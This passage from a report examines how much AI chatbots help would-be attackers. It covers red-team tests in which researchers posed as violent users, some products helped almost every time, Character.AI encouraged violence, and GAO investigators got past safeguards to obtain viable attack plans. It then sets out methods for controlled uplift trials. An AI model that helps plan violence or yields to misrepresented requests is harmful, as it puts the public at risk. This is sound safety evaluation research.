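The findings don't transfer easily to low-resource attackers, because these factions have fought a war for years and can assign members to learn a new tool. An experienced fighter may notice a chatbot's mistake that a lone beginner would miss, but a correct answer might help the beginner more. Interviews with an armed group can't show which of these differences matters more.

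## Tests of whether chatbots help would-be attackers

Few plots involving chatbots are public, so researchers have also posed as attackers, asked chatbots for help and recorded the answers. Since late 2025, a campaign group, a counter-terrorism organisation and a US government watchdog have run such tests. In all three, chatbots answered many requests that they should have refused. It is less clear whether the answers would have made anyone more capable.

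### How often chatbots gave help

In November and December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as users interested in committing violence. Their scenarios reflected real kinds of attack in the United States and the EU, including school shootings and assassinations of politicians (Security Management, *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*). They ran 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots, using accounts for fictional 13-year-old boys (Engadget, *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). The ten included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Replika, the companion app that Jaswant Singh Chail used before he went to Windsor.

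The researchers collected more than 700 responses and counted about 75% of them as assistance, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. That is around four responses per chatbot-scenario pair, or a little over 70 per chatbot.

Perplexity and Meta AI helped in virtually every interaction, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. If the researchers collected the same number of responses from each product, the eight products other than Claude and My AI must have helped in between 81% and 94% of responses on average. An attacker could try several chatbots and use the most permissive, so the 75% average may understate how easily a persistent person could get an answer.

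Gizmodo considered the findings striking but limited in scope and statistical rigour. With about 70 responses per chatbot, a measured rate of 75% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The margin is probably wider, because several responses came from the same scenario. The sample is large enough to distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but not to rank the chatbots that scored between them with any confidence.

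CCDH's summary lists high-profile assassinations among the attacks that eight of the ten chatbots were regularly willing to help plan. But the 75% rate covers all 18 scenarios, so it is a poor guide to how chatbots respond when the target is a politician. If six of the scenarios concerned politicians, for example, the rate for those six could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Even a separate rate for politicians might not apply to heads of state or government, because most politicians are neither.

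Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases, including against public figures. As with Chail, encouragement could affect what someone wants to do without making them more capable of doing it.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, asked far more questions but held no conversations. In 2026 it put almost 2,500 single prompts to 27 leading AI models, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). The prompts form a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Around a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*. That figure is a share of all the responses, so it doesn't show how many of the models helped.

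That average depends heavily on the mix of questions. The German broadcaster DW reports that models refused around 80% of questions about one type of weapon but only about a third of those about several others. A benchmark with a larger share of questions about the first type would have made the same models look safer.

The two results are not comparable enough to show that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, even though help fell from 75% of responses to a third. CCDH and CNN tested consumer products using a young persona and violent scenarios, while Tech Against Terrorism tested a different list of models with different questions. The two tests also used separate judgements of what counted as help. Asking the same questions again would measure change much better, and a fixed benchmark makes this easy.

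The benchmark uses single questions, but people using a chatbot can try again after a refusal or ask for the rest of a partial answer. It could therefore understate what a patient user would obtain. It could also overstate how useful the answers are, because one good answer is a small part of what a person needs to finish a task.

### Complete plans from four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending and policy for Congress, tried to get complete plans from the four most-used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It tested them in the spring of 2026 without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked for the study. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 16 October, but GAO made it public on 18 November.

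After discussions with experts, GAO chose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Neither scenario involved a political leader. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and referred to them by letter, so readers cannot tell which company's product gave which plan.

All four chatbots refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators bypassed the safeguards each time. Each chatbot then produced a plan in less than 12 hours. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the study, says the limit was 24 working hours, after which GAO would have ended a test that had produced no potentially feasible information.

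The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. They built nothing and, for reasons of safety and time, didn't verify every step. Brinsa reports that GAO counted a plan as viable if a person could probably carry it out using what the chatbot had supplied. This is a lower standard than predicting that an attack would succeed, which also depends on things like the weather and the police.

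The plans also contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that investigators found roads in the wrong place in one case and an obstacle the chatbot had overlooked in another. Brinsa mentions a proposed date when nothing was happening at the location. None of these errors led GAO to reject a plan, and a real attacker might have noticed them by visiting the place. But they show that a chatbot's confident answer needs checking, which takes time and some judgement.

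| | CCDH and CNN | Tech Against Terrorism | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November and December 2025 | 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Systems tested | 10 chatbots | 27 models | 4 chatbots |
| Requests | 18 scenarios | Almost 2,500 single questions | 2 scenarios, with repeated questions |
| What the testers counted | Responses that helped | Responses that helped | Chatbots that gave a viable plan |
| Result | About 75% | About a third | 4 out of 4 |

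GAO tested each of four chatbots once, and all four tests succeeded, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). If every test had the same chance of success, that chance could be as low as about 47%, using the usual 5% threshold. Safeguards that fail half the time against a determined tester would still be poor. GAO did not name the chatbots, and one test of each could not have shown that one was safer than another.

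### What the companies replied

Meta, Google and OpenAI responded to the CCDH and CNN study by pointing to changes they had made since the tests, Engadget reports. OpenAI also criticised the study's methods. The study's weaknesses include the small number of responses per chatbot and the use of one unusual type of user, which make the exact percentages doubtful. They cast much less doubt on the finding that some products helped almost every time, even though the users had signalled an interest in violence.

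All four companies whose chatbots GAO tested told the agency that their products had since improved. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release, and OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but told GAO it could not verify the agency's findings, Mascaro reports. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

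The companies may well have strengthened their safeguards, since they replace their models every few months and knew that outsiders were testing them. But newer models are usually more capable. If a chatbot refuses more often but gives better answers when it complies, the rate of assistance could fall while the uplift to a persistent user rises. Only a test of what users can do would show which change was larger.

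The companies and GAO also measured different things. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three fell short of its current policies, according to Brinsa. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director who worked on the study, said that one company had sorted the responses to more than 300 prompts into rough thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied, according to FedScoop, that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted.

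Both sides could be right. Three failures in 325 is a rate of about 0.9% per response. If each response independently had that chance of failing, someone who received 325 of them would have about a 95% chance of at least one failure:

1 − (1 − 3/325)³²⁵ ≈ 0.95.

Real responses are not independent, because each depends on the conversation so far, but even a very low failure rate per response offers little protection against someone who asks hundreds of questions. An attacker could also build part of a plan from answers that no policy forbids. The rate per response is a sensible way for the company to track safeguards across millions of users, but an investigator interested in attackers can learn more from the result of the whole conversation.

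One company suspended GAO's covert account after the test. By then the investigators had the information, but a real attacker who asked hundreds of questions would have left the company with a long record that it could pass to the police. Someone who read the same material in a library would leave a much smaller record.

### Hours instead of weeks or months

GAO's claim about speed comes closest to a claim about uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans was not new, but says the chatbots could turn it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". On this account, AI saved the investigators time but gave them no information they could not have found elsewhere.

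The hours come from GAO's tests, but the agency's summary gives no source for the weeks or months and doesn't describe anyone attempting the task without AI. An experienced investigator's estimate would have some value, but people who plan covert operations for a living may have little idea how long a beginner would take with a search engine, and the answer surely varies a lot between beginners. The comparison would have been more convincing if GAO had given a second team the same scenarios and 24 hours but no chatbot, as a controlled study would.

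The two periods may also cover different amounts of work. The 12 hours it took the chatbots to produce the plans apparently exclude the expert reviews and site visits through which GAO found the mistakes. A person planning without AI would probably do some of that checking along the way. If only the weeks or months include checking, the comparison overstates how much time the chatbots save. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

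Even if the saving is as large as GAO suggests, it would apply only to planning. If someone would otherwise spend four weeks of a 12-week preparation on planning, doing it in a day would shorten the whole preparation by about a third. Few of the attackers in the Secret Service's study seem to have been in a hurry anyway.

Faster planning could also give parents and police less time to notice something wrong, and someone who would have lost interest during weeks of reading might keep going if they had a plan the same evening. Slow preparation may stop a fair number of people, but nobody has counted them. GAO's tests can't show how many would give up, because its investigators were paid to continue.

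Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and plans a hearing on AI risks, nevertheless said the threat to public safety was "no longer theoretical". That fairly describes the safeguards, which failed in every test. GAO concluded that it could have caused grave harm if its staff had been malicious and carried out the plans. But untrained people often fail when they try to carry out a plan, and the investigators never attempted that step.

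### Who asked and who judged

GAO's investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, according to Brinsa. The pose affected what the chatbots could infer about them, but the investigators still had their own knowledge. An experienced investigator can tell a useful answer from a vague one and knows what is still missing. A beginner may accept the first plausible plan, including its mistakes, or give up after several refusals.

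In other respects the investigators may have done worse than a real attacker would. They had at most 24 working hours for each chatbot, whereas an obsessive person could spend months. They also worked on scenarios that experts had helped choose, while an attacker may already have local knowledge or a skill from work. So it is hard to say whether professional testers get more or less from a chatbot than the people they imitate. This probably varies by person, which is a reason to test many people instead of a few investigators.

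The 13-year-old persona in the CCDH and CNN study is further from the typical attacker on a political leader, since the youngest person in the Secret Service's study was 16. The persona is better suited to testing whether companies protect children, which also matters. But adult researchers chose the questions, so the study shows how chatbots treat an account that appears to belong to a 13-year-old and doesn't show what a real 13-year-old would think to ask.

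CCDH and CNN's researchers also differed from many attackers by signalling an interest in violence, which should have made refusal easy. A chatbot that helped them anyway has weak safeguards, but one that refused might still help a user who hid that interest. Claude's better result is therefore weaker evidence of how it would respond to cautious attackers than to careless ones.

The results depend as much on who judged the answers as on who asked the questions. GAO was right to consult specialists, because an investigator without technical training could mistake a fluent but useless plan for a dangerous one. A bomb squad commander can judge whether technical information is correct, but has a harder time judging whether a beginner could use it, because specialists fill in missing details without noticing.

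A bread recipe has the same problem. A baker who reads "knead until smooth" knows how the dough should feel and would call the recipe complete. Someone who has never made bread may stop after two minutes and end up with a dense loaf. A baker can spot the wrong quantity of salt, but giving the recipe to a beginner is a better way to find out whether a beginner can follow it.

GAO's standard for viability has a weakness because it refers to what "a person" could probably do but doesn't specify the person's training, money or helpers. Among the reasons for doing the study, the agency's summary describes advances in AI as "empowering less-skilled individuals", but GAO did not design its tests to confirm this. The tests show what its own investigators could obtain from a chatbot.

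### Why a search engine would fail these tests

Tech Against Terrorism compared models' answers with a standard of usefulness, but not with what a would-be attacker could have found or done without the model. Its benchmark therefore measured assistance rather than uplift, although its press release says that about a third of responses gave a would-be attacker "usable uplift".

A search engine returns pages for almost any query and rarely refuses, so a test that counted useful responses to violent requests might well rate it as less safe than many chatbots. Yet internet search is the usual baseline for measuring uplift, so its own uplift is zero by definition. Perplexity, one of the two products that helped CCDH and CNN's researchers almost every time, is built around web search. Some of what it gave them was therefore presumably easy to find online already, though the way it organised the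 material could still have saved time or made it easier to understand.

Researchers who study extremism have raised the same issue. Neves, a research manager at the organisation Moonshot, is quoted by DW asking whether an AI system gives people anything they could not otherwise get, and whether that makes a qualitative difference. Neves's colleague Klein sees language models as a continuation of earlier disruptive technologies.

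Tests like these could add an inexpensive comparison with a search engine. Researchers could give a research assistant a few minutes to search for the same questions and collect the best material, then have judges score it alongside the chatbots' answers without knowing which was which. If the chatbots' answers scored no higher, large uplift from the information alone would be unlikely. If they scored much higher, the case for an expensive trial with human participants would be stronger. The scores still wouldn't show what a beginner could do with the answers.

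The rate of assistance sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on uplift. A chatbot could answer every forbidden question and add nothing if its answers only repeat facts from an encyclopedia. Even a chatbot that refuses all of those questions could help someone organise their time better.

Tech Against Terrorism also found that open models complied with almost every request once someone had removed their safety controls. Testing whether these models will comply therefore reveals little about how much they help an attacker, which depends on how good their advice is and whether the attacker can use it.

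## How a controlled study measures uplift

In a controlled study of uplift, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without a chatbot. With enough participants, the groups should start out about equally skilled and motivated, so a large gap between their results probably comes from the chatbot.

### People alone, AI alone, and people with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three groups. In one, people work without AI but with ordinary tools such as a search engine. In another, the AI system attempts the same task alone. In a third, people use the AI system through the interface they would have in real life.

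A controlled study measures uplift by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Comparing the people who have AI with the AI working alone shows whether they contributed anything or just passed on its output.

Suppose 20 of 100 people manage to program a classroom robot using only the internet, and 30 of 100 manage it with a chatbot. If the chatbot alone succeeds in 45 of 100 attempts, people are getting less out of it than they could, perhaps because they ignore good suggestions. If it succeeds alone in only 5 of 100, people are supplying something it lacks. The uplift is 10 percentage points in both cases, but the first should worry a safety researcher more, because users could gain a lot by relying more on the chatbot.

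Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), where HAI is the performance of people with AI, H is that of people alone, and AI is that of AI alone. In the example, S is 0.67 if the chatbot succeeds alone 45 times and 1.5 if it succeeds 5 times. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that on computer-based tasks, AI models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, which puts S below 1.

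A harmless robotics experiment shows how quickly the AI-alone result can change. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The organisers randomly assigned four to a team with Claude, the company's AI model, and four to a team without it. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. The organisers had already checked that the Claude model of the time could not do the tasks alone, so the people must have contributed something.

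Less than a year later, the follow-up *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested a newer model working alone on four of those tasks. The model took under 10 minutes on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. A researcher still had to plug in the laptop and approve the model's commands. No team used the newer model, so the follow-up can't show whether people would help or hinder it.

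### The ratio and the difference

Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure of uplift is the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance without it. A value of 1 means AI made no difference, 5 means people performed five times as well with it, and anything below 1 means they did worse.

The table gives two invented results. The 95% intervals show roughly how far the true values could plausibly be from the measured ones.

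| Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Ratio U | 95% interval for U | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 10 points | −2 to +22 |
| 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 3 | 0.3 to 28 | 2 points | −2 to +6 |

The interval for the first difference comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.12.

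Neither study shows that the chatbot helped, because both intervals for the difference include zero. The second is especially weak evidence because it had only four successes. If the chatbot made no difference, those four would still split unevenly between the groups about 62% of the time.

Reporting only the ratio or only the difference would mislead, even if the measured values were exactly right. The second chatbot looks twice as powerful as the first when judged by the ratio, but it enables only one extra person in 50 to finish the task, compared with one in 10 for the first.

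*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a standard checklist for reporting medical trials, calls for both the ratio and the difference between groups whenever the outcome is yes or no. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of an earlier version of the checklist, explains why. A ratio alone can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare, but ratios tend to vary less than differences do across groups with different baseline rates.

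The second reason matters because attackers may succeed less often than the study's participants. If one in 100 participants could do a task without a chatbot, perhaps only one in 1,000 attackers could. A chatbot that tripled the participants' success rate, to three in 100, might also triple the attackers', to three in 1,000. It is very unlikely to add the same two percentage points to the attackers' rate. Researchers could therefore use the ratio to estimate the effect on a different group, then convert it into a difference to see how many people it involves.

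Reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of medical trials report both figures, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*.

Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio partly because it has no units, which lets readers compare studies that measured accuracy, speed or quality. Such comparisons are risky because ratios of success rates have a ceiling and ratios of speeds don't. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so U can't exceed 1/H. If 30% of people finish a task unaided and everyone finishes it with AI, U is only 3.3. That is below 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety.

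The ratio also fails when H is zero, because U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag". They infer that AI has let people do something they previously could not do at all, and think such a system needs the closest scrutiny.

This inference makes sense if a person really had no chance without AI, but a control group with no successes doesn't prove that. If none of 100 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if none of 10 succeed, it could be as high as about 26%. A single success in the group with AI would raise the flag, though it could easily be luck. If nobody in either group succeeds, U is zero divided by zero, and the task was probably too hard for the study to measure anything.

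### The dispute over statistics

Researchers disagree about how large an uplift study has to be, and about whether it should test for an effect at all.

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If a chatbot truly raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, a study with 100 people in each group has a power of about 38%, so it would usually miss the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want a power of at least 95%, because they think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. In this example, that would take about 480 people in each group. Few studies are that large. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their interview study, reports a median of 110 participants per study across 16 studies.

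A study needs fewer participants if only large effects matter. If 5% of people succeed without AI, about 80 people in each group would give a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase in the success rate. But a study of that size would miss a doubling about three times in four, so researchers would first have to justify treating a doubling as harmless.

Vaccaro and colleagues also object when researchers treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand the largest effect they would count as negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is five percentage points, and 20 of 100 people succeed without AI and 22 of 100 with it. The difference is two points, but the 90% interval, which this test normally uses, runs from about −7.5 to +11.5, so the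 chatbot could still have a sizeable effect. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 0 to +4, and researchers could fairly claim that any gain was below five points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* focuses more on avoiding false positives. Its 33 guidelines draw on medicine, psychology and other fields. Most researchers accept a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The guidelines lower that threshold to 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In the example of 20% and 30%, a study would need about 730 people in each group to meet the stricter threshold with 95% power. The paper also recommends treating the strength of evidence as a matter of degree and always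 reporting the size of the effect with its interval. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better studies.

These two positions conflict mainly when a study is too small to keep both kinds of error rare. A safety agency that will respond to a worrying result by running a larger study can tolerate false alarms. If the result would permanently restrict a useful product, or become the standard citation for what AI can do, the stricter threshold makes more sense.

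After their pilot study at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what participants did, which mistakes they made and how they used the AI, and they consider observers' notes just as important as the numbers.

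Their pilot was too small to show reliably whether ChatGPT helped. Ten laboratory employees with no experience of practical biology attempted a standard three-day procedure, five with internet access only and five with ChatGPT as well. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group finished. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about half the time. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the ChatGPT group, the smallest gap possible with seven successes. Staff had also helped participants who got stuck, so the totals don't show what either group could do unaided.

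The observations were more useful. In an earlier version of the study, the chatbot repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Even without a significance test, this shows that a chatbot can confuse a beginner about physical equipment, and it suggests where a developer might look for further problems.

But the argument against testing goes too far. Studies recruit many people and assign them randomly because people differ. Those differences make a study more expensive, but they don't make its result meaningless. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Some companies do, because their safety policies call for stronger safeguards once a model gives too much uplift. Observation can show how a chatbot helps, but deciding whether it helps more than a set amount requires a measurement with a margin of error.

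As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after each failure, the group with AI should have about 100 people, to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

### Harmless tasks in place of harmful ones

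A proxy task is a harmless task that stands in for a harmful one researchers can't test. In a study of attacks on political leaders, the proxy tasks should have nothing to do with leaders, weapons or security. For example, participants could summarise public documents about the history of canals or program a classroom robot to drive in a square. More realistic tasks might teach participants or readers something dangerous, and a more accurate estimate wouldn't justify that risk.

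Harmless tasks can be too unlike an attack to show how much AI would help with one. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that if the task isn't realistic, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Unlike an attacker, someone programming a classroom robot has no reason to be afraid and can ask a teacher for help. The result may be a good estimate of uplift in programming but is a poor one for an attack. It also covers only one way of doing one kind of task, so finding no uplift there doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

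*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, includes further trade-offs described by researchers with experience of uplift studies. A study can follow a long process from start to finish or examine one part closely, but rarely both. Tasks done entirely on paper are easier to run, but many of the researchers doubted that writing a plan is a realistic proxy for carrying one out.

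Romero-Severson and colleagues give five criteria for choosing a task. Above all, it must be safe even if participants make mistakes. It should also be hard enough that few people can finish it without AI, though their own task wasn't. It should suit the kind of attacker being studied, let people who fail one part attempt the next, and produce results that don't depend on an observer's opinion. A task using a classroom robot does well on most of these criteria. For example, observers can judge the result objectively because the robot either returns to its starting point or doesn't.

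Dividing the task into parts also gives researchers more successes to compare. If four parts in a row each stop half of the participants, only about 6% will finish, and a study of ordinary size will have too few successes to compare the groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had this problem with its main outcome. If everyone attempts every part, researchers can compare the groups on each of the four parts, with about half of the participants succeeding each time.

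Researchers also need evidence that uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the harmful task. They can't check this directly, because measuring uplift on the harmful task would be unethical. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring each task on qualities such as its complexity and the expertise and tools it requires, then using the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would show that results on one task predict results on similar tasks before applying them to less similar ones.

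Here, such a check could use only harmless tasks. If a chatbot's uplift in summarising documents about canals predicts its uplift in summarising documents about beekeeping and tax, the task probably measures uplift in summarising generally. If it doesn't predict uplift in programming the robot, the study needs a separate programming task. Inferring uplift on a harmful task from results on harmless ones would still require judgement.

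Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are preliminary. They suggest in one place that a proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on another task, but elsewhere that a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which would explain only about 6%. In their worked example, two tasks with a similarity of 0.78 have an 88% chance of meeting the standard, but with the same assumed values, two tasks with no similarity would have a 68% chance.

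Collecting real data would take a lot of work, because distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero takes more than 60 pairs of tasks, and each pair requires two measurements of uplift. Until those data exist, researchers should report results on proxy tasks only as results on those tasks.

### Participants, time and practice

Researchers can't recruit would-be assassins, so they have to recruit participants who resemble them in the ways that affect performance. Students and company employees are convenient but often unsuitable. McCaslin and colleagues note that staff at AI companies may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and that coworkers may help one another.

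The attackers in the Secret Service's study differed widely in age and education, so a mixed sample of adults without relevant expertise would resemble low-resource attackers more than a class of engineering students would. Researchers should record participants' education, technical experience and use of AI before assigning them to groups, to check whether the groups are similar and whether AI helps some people more than others. The second check requires about four times as many people as testing for an overall effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines*.

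Motivation is harder to imitate, because volunteers may want to stop sooner than an obsessive attacker would. Researchers can pay bonuses for success, but these also give the control group a reason to cheat by secretly using a chatbot. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that payment could attract people with unusual motives, and that it must not be large enough to pressure anyone into taking part.

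When people work in teams, each team counts as one participant. *Project Fetch* involved eight people in two teams, so it produced only two independent results. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team using it would have had an even chance of being faster. A study of small groups of attackers would need many teams, however many people were in each.

Measured uplift can depend heavily on how much time participants have. Suppose that after one day, 10 of 100 people have finished a task without AI and 30 of 100 with it, but that after two weeks the totals are 38 and 40. U falls from 3 to about 1.05, and the difference falls from 20 points to 2. In this example, the chatbot mostly saved time for people who would have finished anyway. Since most attackers in the Secret Service's study took weeks or longer, a study lasting one afternoon could greatly overstate how many more of them would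 succeed with AI. It could also understate the increase if people need weeks to learn to use the chatbot well.

One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that someone who had never used generative AI would show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can measure uplift for people as they are now, or they can train participants first and estimate what they could do later. Both groups should receive any training. Otherwise, the group with AI might learn something about the task from the training, which would make the chatbot look more useful than it is.

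Participants who already depend on AI cause a different problem. Everyone in *Project Fetch* used Claude daily, and the team without it found its absence strange. Anthropic acknowledged that people less familiar with AI would probably have shown a smaller gap. With participants like these, an experiment partly measures how much people are hindered by losing a familiar tool, which is a poor guide to how much AI would help a beginner.

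### The chatbot and the control group

Researchers must choose whether to test the chatbot with or without its usual safeguards. Testing without them shows the most help the model could give, including to someone who obtained an unprotected copy, while testing with them shows what most users would get. McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to state which version they used, since refusals and deliberately unhelpful answers can reduce performance.

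This comparison is harder with harmless proxy tasks, because safeguards shouldn't block a question about canals. Both versions should therefore perform about equally well, and the result will be close to the uplift without safeguards. To estimate the effect of safeguards, researchers could ask a developer for a version meant to refuse questions about canals and compare it with the normal one. This would show how much safeguards that work only some of the time reduce performance. Researchers would still need to test separately how often the real safeguards work.

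The chatbot should also stay the same throughout the study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model begin to refuse more requests after an update, and lost access to the old version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same stage, the study measures the effect of a changing product, which may still be useful. If it reaches only some of them, their results are no longer comparable with each other. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version.

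The control group needs as much attention as the group with AI, because its members could open a chatbot at home. Drug trials rarely have this problem, since participants can seldom get an experimental drug on their own. Suppose the true success rates are 20% without AI and 30% with it. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses a chatbot and benefits as much as everyone else, the control group's rate rises to 22% and the measured difference falls from 10 percentage points to 8.

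Researchers can lend participants computers that block AI services, monitor participants' computer use, or offer an amnesty afterwards to anyone who admits breaking the rules. Removing rule-breakers from the results can introduce bias, because they may differ from the other participants. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in their assigned group, and that a second analysis estimate the effect of actually using AI.

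### Scoring, ethical review and publication

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so the study can't be blinded the way a drug trial can with a placebo. Some may try harder because they expect AI to help, and others may give up because they know they don't have it. These reactions distort estimates of what the model itself contributes, but they matter less if the goal is to learn how people behave with AI in real life, where users have expectations too.

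Scorers don't need to know which participants had AI. Researchers can remove names and other clues, shuffle the work, and have two people score each item to see whether they agree. A scorer may still recognise a chatbot's style in a written summary. One remedy is to ask participants factual questions about what they learned from the documents. Using robots avoids the problem altogether.

Researchers should also choose their main outcome before they see any results. With 10 unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, a useless chatbot has about a 40% chance of appearing to affect at least one. Registering the plan makes it harder to report only that outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep the plans for sensitive studies in a secure register, where independent experts could review them before the study begins.

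An ethics board should review the study even if its tasks are harmless. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this even where the law doesn't require it. Participants should know that researchers will record their conversations with the chatbot, and should be free to leave. Researchers must also decide how much to tell participants about the study's purpose. Telling them that the canal task stands for part of an attack might upset them or change how they behave, but hiding this would be deception. *Principles and Guidelines* permits deception only if an ethics board approves it and researchers explain it to participants afterwards.

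That paper also recommends that researchers publish their data, materials and instructions to the AI so that others can check the work. McCaslin and colleagues would withhold details that could help someone misuse AI, share those details with an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly favoured consulting an advisory board about what to release and to whom.

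These aims conflict less for attacks on political leaders than in biology, because researchers could safely publish the canal documents, the robot exercise and everyone's scores. The sensitive part would be a detailed account of which attack steps the tasks stood for and where AI helped most, since an attacker could use it as advice. Researchers could give that account to the independent body and still publish the size of each group, the number who finished, both measures of uplift and their intervals.

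## What uplift trials in other fields have found

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of how much AI helps people attack political leaders, or carry out shootings, bombings or other conventional attacks. Researchers have concentrated on hacking and on weapons that could kill thousands. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons since 2023, but no similar comparison seems to exist for conventional weapons. Any estimate for attacks on leaders therefore has to rely on trials in which people wrote plans, worked in a laboratory, attempted hacking exercises or programmed a robot.

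### The 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI

The first sizeable trials were about biology and used the chatbots of 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams play attackers and write plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Specialists scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

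Plans written with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than the internet teams' plans, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. Teams using one of the two chatbots scored 0.12 points higher than the internet teams, and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower. If chatbots made no difference, an average gap of 0.22 points or more would still occur about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that models of that generation did not measurably change the risk.

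OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams: 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 at student level. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks, which specialists marked out of 10 without knowing who had used AI. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4 saved no time.

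Experts apparently gained more from AI than students did, but the difference could come from the model rather than the people. OpenAI gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that answered every question, while the students had the ordinary version, which could refuse. Those numbers therefore may not mean that beginners gain less from AI, which would be reassuring about low-resource attackers.

The lack of significance also depended on a statistical choice. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's result would have been significant without a correction for testing several outcomes at once. The correction was reasonable, but a result that close to the significance threshold is poor evidence that GPT-4 made no difference. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" and said its study could detect only very large effects.

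### Anthropic's planning trial

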